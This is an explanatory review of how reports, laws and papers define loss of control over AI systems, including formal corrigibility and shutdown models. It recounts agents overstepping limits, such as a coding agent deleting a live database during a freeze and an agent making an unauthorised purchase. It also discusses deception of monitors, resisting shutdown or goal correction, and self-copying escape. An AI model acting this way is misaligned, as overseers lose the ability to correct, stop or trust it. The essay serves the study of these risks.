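# Formal and Operational Definitions of Loss of Control over AI Systems

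## The question and the kinds of definition

Researchers, AI companies and lawmakers use the term "loss of control" for situations in which people can no longer effectively direct, correct or stop an AI system. These situations range from an AI system breaking one rule once to humanity permanently losing its say over its own future. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, found that some researchers mean the sudden breakout of a powerful system from a developer's laboratory, some mean a slow growth of dependence on AI across society, and others mean the failure of systems already in use. No single definition is generally accepted, so two people who disagree about how likely loss of control is may have different events in mind.

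In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live company database during a freeze on all changes. (An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by acting through tools.) Fortune (2025) reported that the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. Its user, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, later recovered the data by hand.

Whether that was loss of control depends on the definition. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) tests a wiped database of this kind against two definitions developed through long expert consultations. The case counts as loss of control under the European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which accompanies the EU's AI Act, because that definition concerns whether people can reliably direct a model, and this one ignored a plain order. It does not count under the International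 AI Safety Report, a multinational expert assessment, because that definition requires that people have no clear path to regaining control, and here regaining it was simple.

### Four blanks

A complete definition of loss of control specifies who loses control, over what, to what degree, and for how long. Many published definitions don't specify at least one of these.

Whether control has been lost depends on whose control is meant. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, point out that in the same situation one group may be in control while another has lost it. Lemkin, the user, did not stop the deletion, but Replit, the developer, could still change its product and afterwards separated development databases from live ones. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, consider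 control lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. The International AI Safety Report counts control as lost only when nobody has it, so a single party with a working off switch is enough for control not to be lost.

Most writers define loss of control as people losing control over the AI system itself. Chin and colleagues prefer to start from what people want to keep doing, such as feeding themselves reliably. On this definition, disruption alone can make people lose control, without any AI gaining it. Barrett and colleagues draw on safety engineering and consider a whole arrangement of people, rules and machines that a controller has to keep within set limits. The arrangement can leave those limits even when every part works as designed. The object of control can also be as small as a single boundary that a user relied on. *Losing and Reclaiming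 Control* (2026), a study of public incidents with coding agents, identifies at which of six stages such a boundary stopped holding. In one incident, the tool listed the user's "deny" rules but never checked them. In another, an attempt to move files failed and the software fell back on a command that deletes them.

Definitions differ most on whether loss of control is a matter of degree. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a yes-or-no criterion, under which a single unauthorised effect is loss of control. An unauthorised effect is an observable change in the world caused by an action outside what the operator permits, where the operator is the person or organisation that runs the system and sets its limits. Neither an intention nor an attempt blocked by a safeguard counts. Chin and colleagues treat control as graded, so that losing it over a minor goal need not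 mean losing it over a major one. Stix and colleagues grade events by severity, meaning how many people an event harms and how badly. Underlying these differences is a dispute over whether the definition should include harm. On the more common view, as Barrett and colleagues describe it, loss of control is a dangerous state that may lead to harm. A minority view holds that losing control over an AI is already a psychological harm, whatever follows. A definition that requires harm excludes near misses, while one that does not may include an AI system cheating on a test, which Stix and colleagues think arguably counts as loss of control under the EU Code.

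The last blank is duration, which decided the Replit case. Stix and colleagues speak of persistence, meaning how difficult it is to interrupt the harm once it is under way. They also note that the phrase "no clear path" leaves open whether an event counts if people could regain control, but only with extreme difficulty and at great cost. Speed of onset is a further complication, because a deletion has a time stamp, but a society that hands decisions to AI systems over twenty years may never be able to identify the day it lost control.

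Definitions of loss of control can differ widely. Under Ying and colleagues' definition, an operator loses control of an agent's actions during a task if the agent causes one unauthorised effect, even if the loss lasts only one step. Under the International AI Safety Report's definition, everybody loses control of one or more general-purpose systems, with no clear way to regain it. The first kind of event could happen daily for years without the second ever occurring.

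### From the "control problem" to loss of control

Concern about losing control of AI is older than the phrase "loss of control". Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) calls this the "control problem" and treats it as a case of what economists call the principal–agent problem, in which one party relies on another whose aims may differ. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, describes two versions, one in which a sponsor wants an employee to fulfil the sponsor's wishes and one in which a developer wants the same of an AI. Bostrom thought developers could not solve the second by observing the AI's behaviour, and considered two kinds of remedy. Capability control limits what the system can do, for example by restricting its contact with the outside world or by setting hidden tripwires that trigger a shutdown. Motivation selection shapes the system's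 goals. Bostrom's doubts about relying on observed behaviour are directly relevant to any definition of loss of control based on behaviour alone.

The subtitle of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) mentions "the problem of control". Chin and colleagues take Russell to mean the difficulty of getting highly capable systems to act reliably in accordance with human intentions and interests, a definition that focuses on the machine's objectives. In 2022, the philosopher Sven Nyholm argued that some forms of control over AI might be undesirable, because control over oneself is usually good but control over others may not be.

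The term "loss of control" began to appear in policy documents in 2023. Stix and colleagues cite a British government paper from that year, a 2024 action plan from the firm Gladstone, and, from 2025, the International AI Safety Report, the Singapore Consensus on research priorities, the EU Code, and California's Senate Bill 53. Most of the 130 works they reviewed on the implications of advanced AI did not contain the phrase, and they suspect that it is too new. Other industries already used it, but with meanings that do not transfer well to AI. In aviation it can mean that an aircraft departs from its intended flight path, and in cybersecurity that somebody gains unauthorised access to personal data.

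The term "loss of control" needs a more precise definition now that it has moved from research into law. Researchers can make progress on a loosely stated problem. But Senate Bill 53 lists loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers of the most advanced AI should identify, respond to and report, and a company can report only incidents it can recognise.

### Verbal, formal and operational definitions

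Most of the definitions in these policy documents are verbal, meaning that they use ordinary words and give no mathematical model or test procedure. A formal definition is stated in mathematics, so one can prove consequences from it. An operational definition specifies what to observe or measure to decide whether the term applies.

The idea of an operational definition comes from the physicist Percy Bridgman. He worked at pressures so high that every existing gauge broke down, so he had to ask what "pressure" meant where nobody could yet measure it. In 1927 he wrote that by any concept we mean "nothing more than a set of operations", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) takes as the core of the doctrine. On this view, the length of a table is the result of laying a ruler along it, and the distance to the moon is the result of timing light there and back.

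Measuring length with a ruler and measuring it with a light beam are different operations, so strictly speaking they define two concepts, each of which ought to have its own name. Bridgman accepted this but allowed a shared name for convenience where two procedures give the same numbers over the range in which both work. He thought scientists had to demonstrate this agreement rather than assume it. The philosopher Carl Hempel replied that concepts of length and temperature would then multiply without end, and that science would lose the simple, unified account that scientists want. Donald Gillies objected that if the test is the meaning, nobody can ask whether it is a good test. Later psychologists continued to use operational definitions, but as provisional statements of which evidence they will accept as a sign of something whose meaning is wider. This lets them ask about construct validity,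 the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure.

Suppose one test counts unauthorised effects in a simulated workplace and another checks whether an AI system shuts down on request. Under Bridgman's strict rule, these tests define two concepts. Under his relaxed rule, they may share the name "loss of control" if they agree wherever both apply. But they can disagree. The Replit agent deleted the database, yet nothing in Fortune's account suggests that it would have resisted being switched off. At the far end of the scale is humanity's permanent disempowerment, which no one could responsibly test for. This is a good reason to reject strict operationalism here, since it would make "loss of control" meaningless at that end.

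### Two distinctions that cross

These definitions differ in two separate ways: whether they are written in mathematics or in words, and whether they rest on things that somebody can observe. All four combinations occur, so the kinds don't form a single scale from loose to rigorous, and a mathematical definition can still rest on observable things. Two sources are enough to illustrate the combinations: Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) and the bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025, which Stix and colleagues reproduce.

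| | Rests on what an observer can check | Rests on what an observer cannot check directly |
|---|---|---|
| In mathematics | Obedience: when a person requests shutdown, the system shuts down with probability 1 (Carey and Everitt) | Vigilance: the person requests shutdown whenever shutdown has the higher expected value for that person (Carey and Everitt) |
| In words | The system alters its safety constraints without authorisation (Hawley–Blumenthal bill) | The system pursues goals other than those its designers or operators intended (Hawley–Blumenthal bill) |

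In symbols, obedience is

$$P^{\pi}(S=0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)) = 1.$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions; $H=0$ means that the human requests shutdown, and $S=0$ that the system has in fact shut down. The operator "do" means that someone sets the request from outside, regardless of what the system has done to make a request more or less likely. A tester can do this by pressing the button and watching what the system does. Carey and Everitt call their approach behavioural for this reason, and consider it an advantage that testing needs no access to the system's internals. They contrast it with an earlier verbal account of corrigibility (a system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown), under which the system must not *attempt* to manipulate its programmers. Applying that account requires a theory of what the system intends.

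Vigilance is just as mathematical:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U \mid pa^{H}] < \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0} \mid pa^{H}] \;\Rightarrow\; H=0.$$

$U$ is the human's utility, a number for how good the outcome is by that person's own values; $U_{S=0}$ is that utility if the system were shut down; and $pa^{H}$ is what the person knows when deciding. The formula is exact, but no one can measure $U$ directly, so an observer has to estimate what the person really values before they can tell whether the formula holds.

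The left-hand column has limits too. No finite number of trials can confirm a probability of exactly 1. If a system shuts down in all of 300 independent trials, a tester can exclude, with 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate above roughly 1 per cent, but only for conditions like those of the trials. Observability also depends on the setting. Ying and colleagues also state their definition mathematically, and a program applies it to the record of each run. This is possible because their simulated environment contains a complete list of the actions the operator permits in each situation, the authorised set. In the Replit case, the permissions lay in a freeze and in instructions to the agent, so somebody would have to reconstruct the authorised set before applying the same formula. Similarly, the bill's wording about safety constraints refers to something observable, but becomes operational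 only once somebody specifies which constraints and which logs.

### Control and alignment

Loss of control also differs from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals other than those its developers or users intend. Uuk and colleagues hold that alignment with the developer is sufficient for control but not necessary. A system that robustly pursues its developers' aims stays controllable and may need little supervision. A misaligned system might still be controllable through strong enough safety measures, though Uuk and colleagues note that experts dispute whether such measures could control a highly capable system. Alignment with one party can reduce another's control, as when a model refuses a user's instruction because of how its developer trained it. The claim that alignment is sufficient for control is open to challenge. Stix and colleagues argue that malfunctions could cause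 loss of control even if alignment were solved. Ying and colleagues observed agents that kept to a legitimate task but overstepped their permissions after a summary of earlier work omitted the operator's prohibitions. Whether those agents were misaligned depends on whether respecting the operator's limits is part of the goal or a separate condition on how they may reach it.

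## Definitions in reports and laws, and degrees of loss of control

Official definitions of loss of control are one or two sentences long, and a single phrase can determine which events they cover. The International AI Safety Report changed such a phrase between editions. Barrett and colleagues quote the 2025 wording, which describes a scenario where "one or more general-purpose AI systems" (systems that can perform many kinds of task) "come to operate outside of anyone's control" and there is "no clear path to regaining control". In the February 2026 edition's chapter on the subject, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) changed the second condition to "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible", but the glossary keeps the 2025 wording.

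The two versions can classify the same case differently. Suppose a government knows that cutting power to every large data centre in the country would stop a system but wreck the economy. The path to regaining control is clear but extremely costly, so only the chapter's definition applies. If engineers have no idea how to stop a system, and the fix later turns out to be cheap, only the glossary's definition applies. The newer wording does settle one question that Stix and colleagues raised about the older one, because cases where recovery is possible but ruinously expensive now count as loss of control.

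The 2026 glossary also defines control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it. This is a low requirement for having control, and the report's definition of loss of control applies only when nobody can meet it.

The Singapore Consensus, an international agreement among scientists on research priorities, follows the Safety Report closely. Its 2025 version, as quoted by Stix and colleagues, referred to "advanced AI systems such as AGI", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people can. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) drops the reference to AGI and defines loss of control as scenarios where "advanced AI systems come to operate outside of human control", again "with no clear path to regaining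 control". Its glossary treats control as the activity of monitoring a system and intervening where needed. By that definition, a company that stops monitoring an agent it could still halt has given up control, even though it still has control in the Safety Report's sense.

Some definitions replace the condition about recovery with one about danger. A 2025 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Shanghai starts with the Safety Report's words but ends with "posing catastrophic and existential risks". A RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, describes situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with results that are "unintended and potentially catastrophic".

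The definition in the EU Code of Practice includes neither condition. As Barrett and colleagues reproduce it, the definition concerns "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A second sentence lists possible sources of such risks, including misalignment, deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed. The Code defines a category of risk rather than a kind of event because its purpose is to set out what companies must assess and mitigate.

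### The wording in American law

California's Senate Bill 53 uses the term "loss of control" without defining it. The enacted text, reproduced in the legal database AGORA as *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), lists "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" as a critical safety incident. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The clause covers a loss of control that injures even one person, but not one that causes only property damage, however large.

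Two other clauses cover some of what this one leaves out. The first requires a developer to report harm that results when a "catastrophic risk" materialises. Such risks include a foreseeable and material risk that a model will evade the control of its developer or user and, in a single incident, contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than one billion dollars of property damage. The second requires a developer to report a model that uses deception to subvert its controls or monitoring, even if no harm results, provided that the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. If a model copied itself to an outside server and hurt nobody, the deception clause may apply if it deceived its developer to get there, but it is hard to find a clause that would apply if it used a connection somebody had left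 open.

Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Starting in 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers. The law does not define loss of control, so these annual recommendations do not cover that term.

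Other states have followed California. On July 6, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed Senate Bill 315, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini describes as largely modelled on the California law and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the Illinois law lists the same loss-of-control incident as California's and also requires that it cause death or bodily injury. Under the Illinois law, developers have 72 hours to report an incident once they know enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds substantially the same core requirements in all three states. The three laws also exclude some of the same harms from catastrophic risk, such as harm from information that is already public.

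U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a federal bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, defines a "loss-of-control scenario" far more broadly. A system meets the definition if it satisfies any one of seven conditions. The first six are that it "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", breaks rules set by its designers or operators, "alters operational rules or safety constraints without authorization", operates beyond its intended scope, pursues unintended goals, or "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms". The seventh is that it "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity". Only the seventh mentions harm, although a court might take "otherwise" to mean that the drafters had harmful behaviour in mind throughout.

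Read literally, the bill covers trivial events. It defines an AI system as any model, program or tool in the field, so a spam filter that blocks a message its operator told it to allow would count as a loss-of-control scenario. The bill would have the Department of Energy collect data on how likely such scenarios are for a given advanced system. Any widely used model will almost certainly depart from its instructions at least once, so this likelihood would be useful only if testers reported the seven parts separately. In February 2026, AGORA still listed the bill as proposed.

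### Four points of difference

The table compares the definitions on whether people can regain control, whether the wording refers to control or oversight, how capable the system must be, and whether the definition requires harm.

| Definition | Regaining control | Control or oversight | Capability of the system | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report, 2025 | No clear path | Control by anyone | General-purpose | Not required |
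| Safety Report, 2026 chapter | Extremely costly or impossible | Control by anyone | General-purpose | Not required |
| EU Code | No condition | Control: direct, modify, shut down | General-purpose model | Not in the definition, but the wider category requires significant impact |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | No clear path | Human control | "Advanced" (in 2025, "such as AGI") | Not required |
| RAND | No condition | Oversight | Autonomous and general-purpose | Unintended, potentially catastrophic consequences |
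| California SB 53 | No condition | Control, undefined | Trained with over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Death or bodily injury |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | No condition | Both | Any AI system | In one part of seven |

Oversight usually means watching and checking what a system does, while control means being able to change it. Either can fail without the other. If an agent works through the night and nobody reads its logs, oversight has failed, even though anyone on the team could have stopped the agent. If engineers watch and fully understand every step a system takes but cannot interrupt it, they have oversight in the ordinary sense but no control. RAND's wording covers both cases if the consequences are serious enough, because its criterion is whether oversight *constrains* the system.

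Some definitions require the system to be highly capable. Stix and colleagues quote the Gladstone Action Plan, which concerns a future system "so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". This wording excludes a mediocre system that escapes because its operators were careless, whatever it does afterwards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues instead treat capability as a cause. Their definition requires only that the system be general-purpose. They then argue that loss of control as they define it would require a system far more capable than those of early 2026, a propensity to use its capabilities harmfully, and an environment that gives it the opportunity. This approach is better for studying risk, because researchers can discover that they were wrong about how much capability is necessary. California instead uses computing power, which is easy to verify but indicates capability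 only roughly, and the legislature acknowledges in its findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks.

The harm condition matters most for reporting, because it excludes near misses, which engineers in other industries learn from. But a law without the condition would bring in far more reports, many of them about unimportant events. California's deception clause is a compromise, since it covers one kind of near miss that its drafters thought especially informative.

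### Why the EU wording covers present events

Because the EU Code uses the word "reliably", a model can fail its standard even if it obeys nearly all the time. If a model follows 99 instructions out of 100 and nobody can predict which one it will ignore, people can usually direct it, but arguably not reliably. Besides the deleted database, Stix and colleagues give the example of Operator, an OpenAI agent that made a purchase when its user had told it only to find the cheapest option. OpenAI had trained Operator to ask for consent before irreversible actions such as purchases, so both the user's instruction and the developer's training failed to direct it.

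Neither event meets the Safety Report's definition, since Stix and colleagues class both as easy to stop at little or no cost. Bengio, Clare and colleagues say that their scenarios differ from current AI systems behaving in unintended ways.

The scope of the EU wording depends on whether its "or" means losing any one of the three abilities or losing all three. If losing one is enough, a model that disregards an instruction qualifies even though its operator can still switch it off. But a doctor who reports that a patient has lost the ability to walk, speak or eat means that the patient has lost all three. Read that way, the Code would not cover the deleted database or the unwanted purchase, because people could still shut the agents down. The examples that Stix and colleagues give qualify only if losing one ability is enough.

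Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters intended such a broad meaning. The Code lists loss of control as a systemic risk, and a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through the value chain. One unwanted purchase meets neither condition. This is a strong argument against calling the purchase a loss of control in the Code's sense, but the purchase is still relevant. Because the Code defines a risk, a company assessing that risk can treat small failures to follow instructions as evidence about larger ones, without having to decide whether each failure was itself a loss of control.

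### Active and passive loss of control

Barrett and colleagues take the distinction between active and passive loss of control from the 2025 Safety Report. In active loss of control, an AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control, for example by disabling a monitor or resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising meaningful oversight, perhaps because the system is usually right or because checking its work takes too long. This can happen even when every system involved is aligned and does exactly what its users ask.

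The official texts differ widely in how they treat passive loss of control. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues include both the active and passive kinds in their definition. Bengio, Clare and colleagues define passive loss of control in their glossary as the undermining of human control through over-reliance on AI, but their main chapter covers only the active kind. The EU Code's first sentence could cover people who lose the ability to direct a model through disuse, though most of the causes it then lists are model behaviors. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the broadest text in other respects, misses passive loss almost entirely. Every part of its definition describes a system that disobeys, exceeds its scope or behaves unpredictably, so a country that handed its decisions to perfectly obedient systems would fall outside all of them.

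A passive loss can happen in stages. If doctors stop checking an AI system's readings of scans but could start again tomorrow, they have stopped exercising control but are still able to. After some years, they may no longer read scans well enough to check the system. Bengio, Clare and colleagues cite a clinical study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6 per cent lower after several months of working with it. They also cite an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistaken suggestions when doing so took extra effort. These findings concern individuals' skills and habits, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues call it highly speculative that such effects could add up to wider damage across institutions.

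Whether a loss of control is active or passive does not determine how fast it happens. An active loss can be slow, as when a system collects one extra permission a month, and a passive loss can be fast if a company hands over a whole department to AI systems in a week. Barrett and colleagues describe a further contrast in the literature between decisive loss of control, which is an open and quick takeover, and accumulative loss of control, in which threats and vulnerabilities build up until something triggers a collapse.

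The two kinds do not cover every case. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues note that people could deliberately release highly autonomous systems, and they point to existing agents that earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. A person who releases such a system chooses to give up control on behalf of everyone else. Nobody has drifted into dependence, and the system may not be working against the person who released it.

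### Apollo Research's three degrees

Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. A yes-or-no definition that covers both a deleted file and a global catastrophe can't provide such a threshold. Stix and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore identified the kinds of outcome other writers have in mind and sorted them into degrees of loss of control.

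The researchers began with 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, and applied three filters. A passage counted as a scenario only if it gave a detailed account of how events led to an outcome, or a detailed argument for how an AI system could cause one. The scenario then had to fit at least one of four definitions: the EU Code's, the Safety Report's, the Singapore Consensus's or the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's. This left 40 scenarios, of which 12 had an outcome concrete enough for an estimate of its economic cost. For six of these, the researchers found an existing estimate for the same or a very similar event, and for the other six they made rough calculations.

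Four of the twelve end in human extinction. Two involve engineered pandemics and two the disruption of critical infrastructure. The remaining four are a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of human manipulation. The researchers plotted all twelve on a graph with severity on one axis and persistence on the other, and proposed three categories:

- **Deviation** is an event that causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
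- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent, as human extinction would be.

The line between deviation and bounded loss of control comes from US emergency planning. In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies set thresholds for events of national importance. The threshold was $100 million in direct losses for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, and $1 billion for cyberattacks on data. Stix and colleagues took the highest threshold and adjusted it for inflation to about $1.4 billion. The line between bounded and strict loss of control is existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

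Since the costs range so widely, the graph uses a logarithmic scale from 0 to 100, on which one dollar scores 0 and 550 trillion dollars scores 100:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\log_{10}(\text{dollars})}{\log_{10}(5.5 \times 10^{14})}$$

For the threshold of 1.4 billion dollars, the logarithm on top is about 9.146 and the one below is about 14.740, so

$$100 \times \frac{9.146}{14.740} \approx 62.$$

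Each tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points, wherever on the scale it occurs.

| Economic cost of the event | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 million dollars | 41 |
| 100 million dollars | 54 |
| 1.4 billion dollars (the threshold) | 62 |
| 30 billion dollars (the cheapest plotted scenario) | 71 |
| 550 trillion dollars (the top of the scale) | 100 |

Eight scenarios fall into the bounded category, the four extinction scenarios fall into the strict one, and none is a deviation. Stix and colleagues infer that writers do not use "loss of control" for events below the threshold, and they reserve the term for the upper two categories in the rest of their work. They also use this finding as a further argument for reading the EU Code narrowly.

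That inference is weak because the researchers selected works that consider the implications of future AI progress, which were unlikely to include minor present-day incidents. Most of the works don't use the phrase, so they are also poor evidence of how people use it. Nor do the data support a threshold of exactly 1.4 billion dollars. The cheapest scenario costs 30 billion, so a threshold of 100 million or 20 billion would have sorted all twelve the same way. Any case for 1.4 billion has to rest on its usefulness to emergency planners, who already work with thresholds of this kind.

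### What the dollar scale measures

Stix and colleagues plot severity and persistence on separate axes but use the same dollar estimate for both, so every point lies on the diagonal. A separate measure of persistence would be most useful for events in which the two differ sharply. If an AI trading system lost 50 billion dollars in ten minutes and its operator then switched it off, the formula would give about 73 for both severity and persistence, although the harm was easy to interrupt. If a self-copying AI program survived for years on old home routers, where no one could remove it, and did ten million dollars of damage, it would score 47 on both axes despite its extreme persistence.

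The researchers acknowledge the problem, but explain that the literature rarely contains enough detail to estimate persistence separately. They add that events which take longer to interrupt tend to do more damage, as studies of blackouts, heatwaves and recessions suggest. They accept that the two measures can differ, but consider them nearly equivalent for the scenarios on the graph. This is plausible for human extinction, which is as severe and as permanent as an event can be, but the argument is much weaker when someone uses the categories to classify a new incident.

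A second problem is that the scale grades outcomes rather than the loss of control itself. If the same agent makes the same mistake on a hobbyist's server and on a national payment system, the operators have lost control to the same extent, but the scores would differ greatly. An AI system that escapes its developer but has not yet done any damage would count as a deviation at most, while under the Safety Report's definition it could be a central example. Persistence is more closely related to control, since Stix and colleagues define it partly as the difficulty of preventing the system from taking further harmful actions, but the graph omits this information because they replace persistence with a dollar figure.

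They chose outcomes because most scenarios had several overlapping causes that they could not consistently separate. They also recognise that harm can come later than the loss of control. They think society could already be on course for a bounded or strict loss without any visible damage, and that some deviations may be early warnings of one. A low score is therefore weak evidence of how much danger remains.

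Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment from their scheme because its uncertain nature does not suit their method. Its cost in dollars would also be hard to estimate, since an economy could keep growing while the people in it lost their influence over it. The wording of the strict category might still cover permanent disempowerment, because existential catastrophe includes the destruction of humanity's potential, but the dollar scale offers no way to place it there.

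The researchers describe the boundaries between the three categories as inexact and intended to give people intuitions, and the line for existential catastrophe as illustrative. They also note that extinction may be overrepresented because its cost is easier to calculate than that of more complicated events. They suggest that later work could instead measure severity by effects on people's health or wellbeing. As rough guides, the categories are helpful for asking somebody which size of event they mean.

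### Warning levels

Another approach is to grade the evidence that a loss of control may be coming. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, by the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, borrows a method from intelligence agencies, which look for agreed signs of an approaching threat. It defines loss of control as a hypothetical state in which the system "diverges from authorized constraints" and its operator is "no longer able to prevent, constrain, or revert" the unintended results. The deleted database meets the first condition but does not clearly meet the second, since its owner could recover the data.

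The institute monitors seven indicators: scheming (the covert pursuit of misaligned goals), manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation and drift. In goal misgeneralisation, a system competently pursues a goal that matched its developers' intentions in training but departs from them in new situations. Drift is a gradual weakening of a system's alignment during use. The warning level depends on where and how often these indicators appear.

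| Level | What observers have found |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators in research, testing or use |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use, with consistent patterns across different settings |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, signs of strategic concealment, and measurable harm |
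| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrective measures ineffective, and harm at scale |

Only level 5 meets the institute's own definition of loss of control. Levels 1 to 4 are grades of warning, whereas a bounded loss of control in Stix and colleagues' scheme is an actual loss that has already done great damage. If an agent in real use copied itself to an outside server without causing harm, the escape would therefore hardly register on the dollar scale, but on the institute's scale it would be at least an isolated incident, and so a reason to move to level 2. This makes the institute's scale considerably more useful to an authority that wants to act before anybody is hurt.

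The levels combine frequency, setting, concealment and harm in a single ranking, but these do not always rise together. A single incident that causes measurable harm has one feature of level 2 and one of level 4, and it is unclear from the short descriptions which level applies. The counts also depend on how many people are looking and how many systems are in use, so the level could rise because reporting had improved. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that all seven indicators have already appeared in experiments and in deployed systems, which suggests at least level 2 by its own criteria. It also states that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control does not yet exist. Both statements can be true only if seeing the indicators falls far short of showing that an operator could no longer intervene.

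## Control as the ability to correct or shut down a system

The EU Code's definition concerns people's ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. Researchers began trying to express that ability in mathematics about ten years before the Code. They call the matching property of an AI system corrigibility. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out four minimum criteria for a corrigible system:

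1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least tells the programmers when one breaks.
4. It preserves their ability to correct or stop it, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

A system can fail these criteria without any instinct for survival. If it chooses whatever leads to the highest expected score on some goal, it will usually score higher if it keeps running and its goal stays unchanged. So if its programmers gave it the wrong goal, it has an incentive to resist when they try to correct the goal. Soares and colleagues doubt that penalties for deception would solve this, because the system would still gain by finding a form of influence that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare such penalties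 to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. They wanted a design in which the incentive to resist never arises.

"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) studies the shutdown problem, a small version of the problem of building an AI system that accepts correction. The task is to find a goal for an agent that meets five requirements. The agent must shut down when somebody presses a button. It must have no incentive to prevent the press, and no incentive to cause it. It may build other agents only if they obey the button too. Otherwise, it should do its normal job. The paper found no goal that meets all five requirements.

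### A causal model of shutdown

Obedience and vigilance are two of the three conditions in Carey and Everitt's account of control. Both belong to a model with five variables, in which each can influence the ones after it:

$$D_1 \to H \to D_2 \to S \to U$$

$D_1$ is what the AI does before the person decides anything, such as what it tells them. $H$ is the person's request, where $H=0$ means "shut down". $D_2$ is the AI's response to the request. $S$ records whether the AI and any subagents (other systems it has set to work) have shut down, where $S=0$ means that all of them have. $U$ is how well things turn out by the person's values, with zero as a neutral level.

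The model separates the AI's response from the shutdown itself because either can happen without the other. An AI may try to stop and fail if it earlier started programs that it can no longer control. A person may also unplug the system, which stops it regardless of how it would have responded. The model contains only one request, but Carey and Everitt treat it as a snapshot of a longer interaction. At any moment, everything the AI has done so far counts as $D_1$.

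### Three conditions and three failures

Carey and Everitt call a system *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions. As before, $\pi$ is the system's policy, $pa^H$ is what the person knows when deciding, and $U_{S=0}$ is the utility the person would get if the system were shut down.

| Condition | Formula | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience | $P^{\pi}(S=0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)) = 1$ | The person asks for shutdown and the system keeps running |
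| Vigilance | $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U \mid pa^{H}] < \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0} \mid pa^{H}] \Rightarrow H=0$, with probability 1 | The person should ask for shutdown and doesn't |
| Caution | $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}] \geq 0$ | The person can stop the system, but is left worse off than the neutral level |

Carey and Everitt define control as the combination of obedience, vigilance and caution. Negating their definition gives a definition of loss of control, in which at least one of the three fails. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to assign patients to wards. Obedience fails if staff order the system to stop and a copy in another data centre continues to assign patients. Vigilance fails if the system makes dangerous assignments and nobody objects, either because its reports hide them or because nobody reads the reports any more. Caution fails if the hospital has dismissed everyone who could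 do the work by hand, so that stopping the system would lead to deaths.

A system can fail on caution alone. Suppose continuing to use the hospital's system has an expected value of −5 for the patients and stopping it has an expected value of −20. Well-informed staff will rightly not ask it to stop, though it would stop if they did. They have still lost something important, and the situation would count as loss of control under the 2026 Safety Report chapter if regaining control were "extremely costly" for everybody. A system also fails on caution if it has already done damage that shutdown can't undo.

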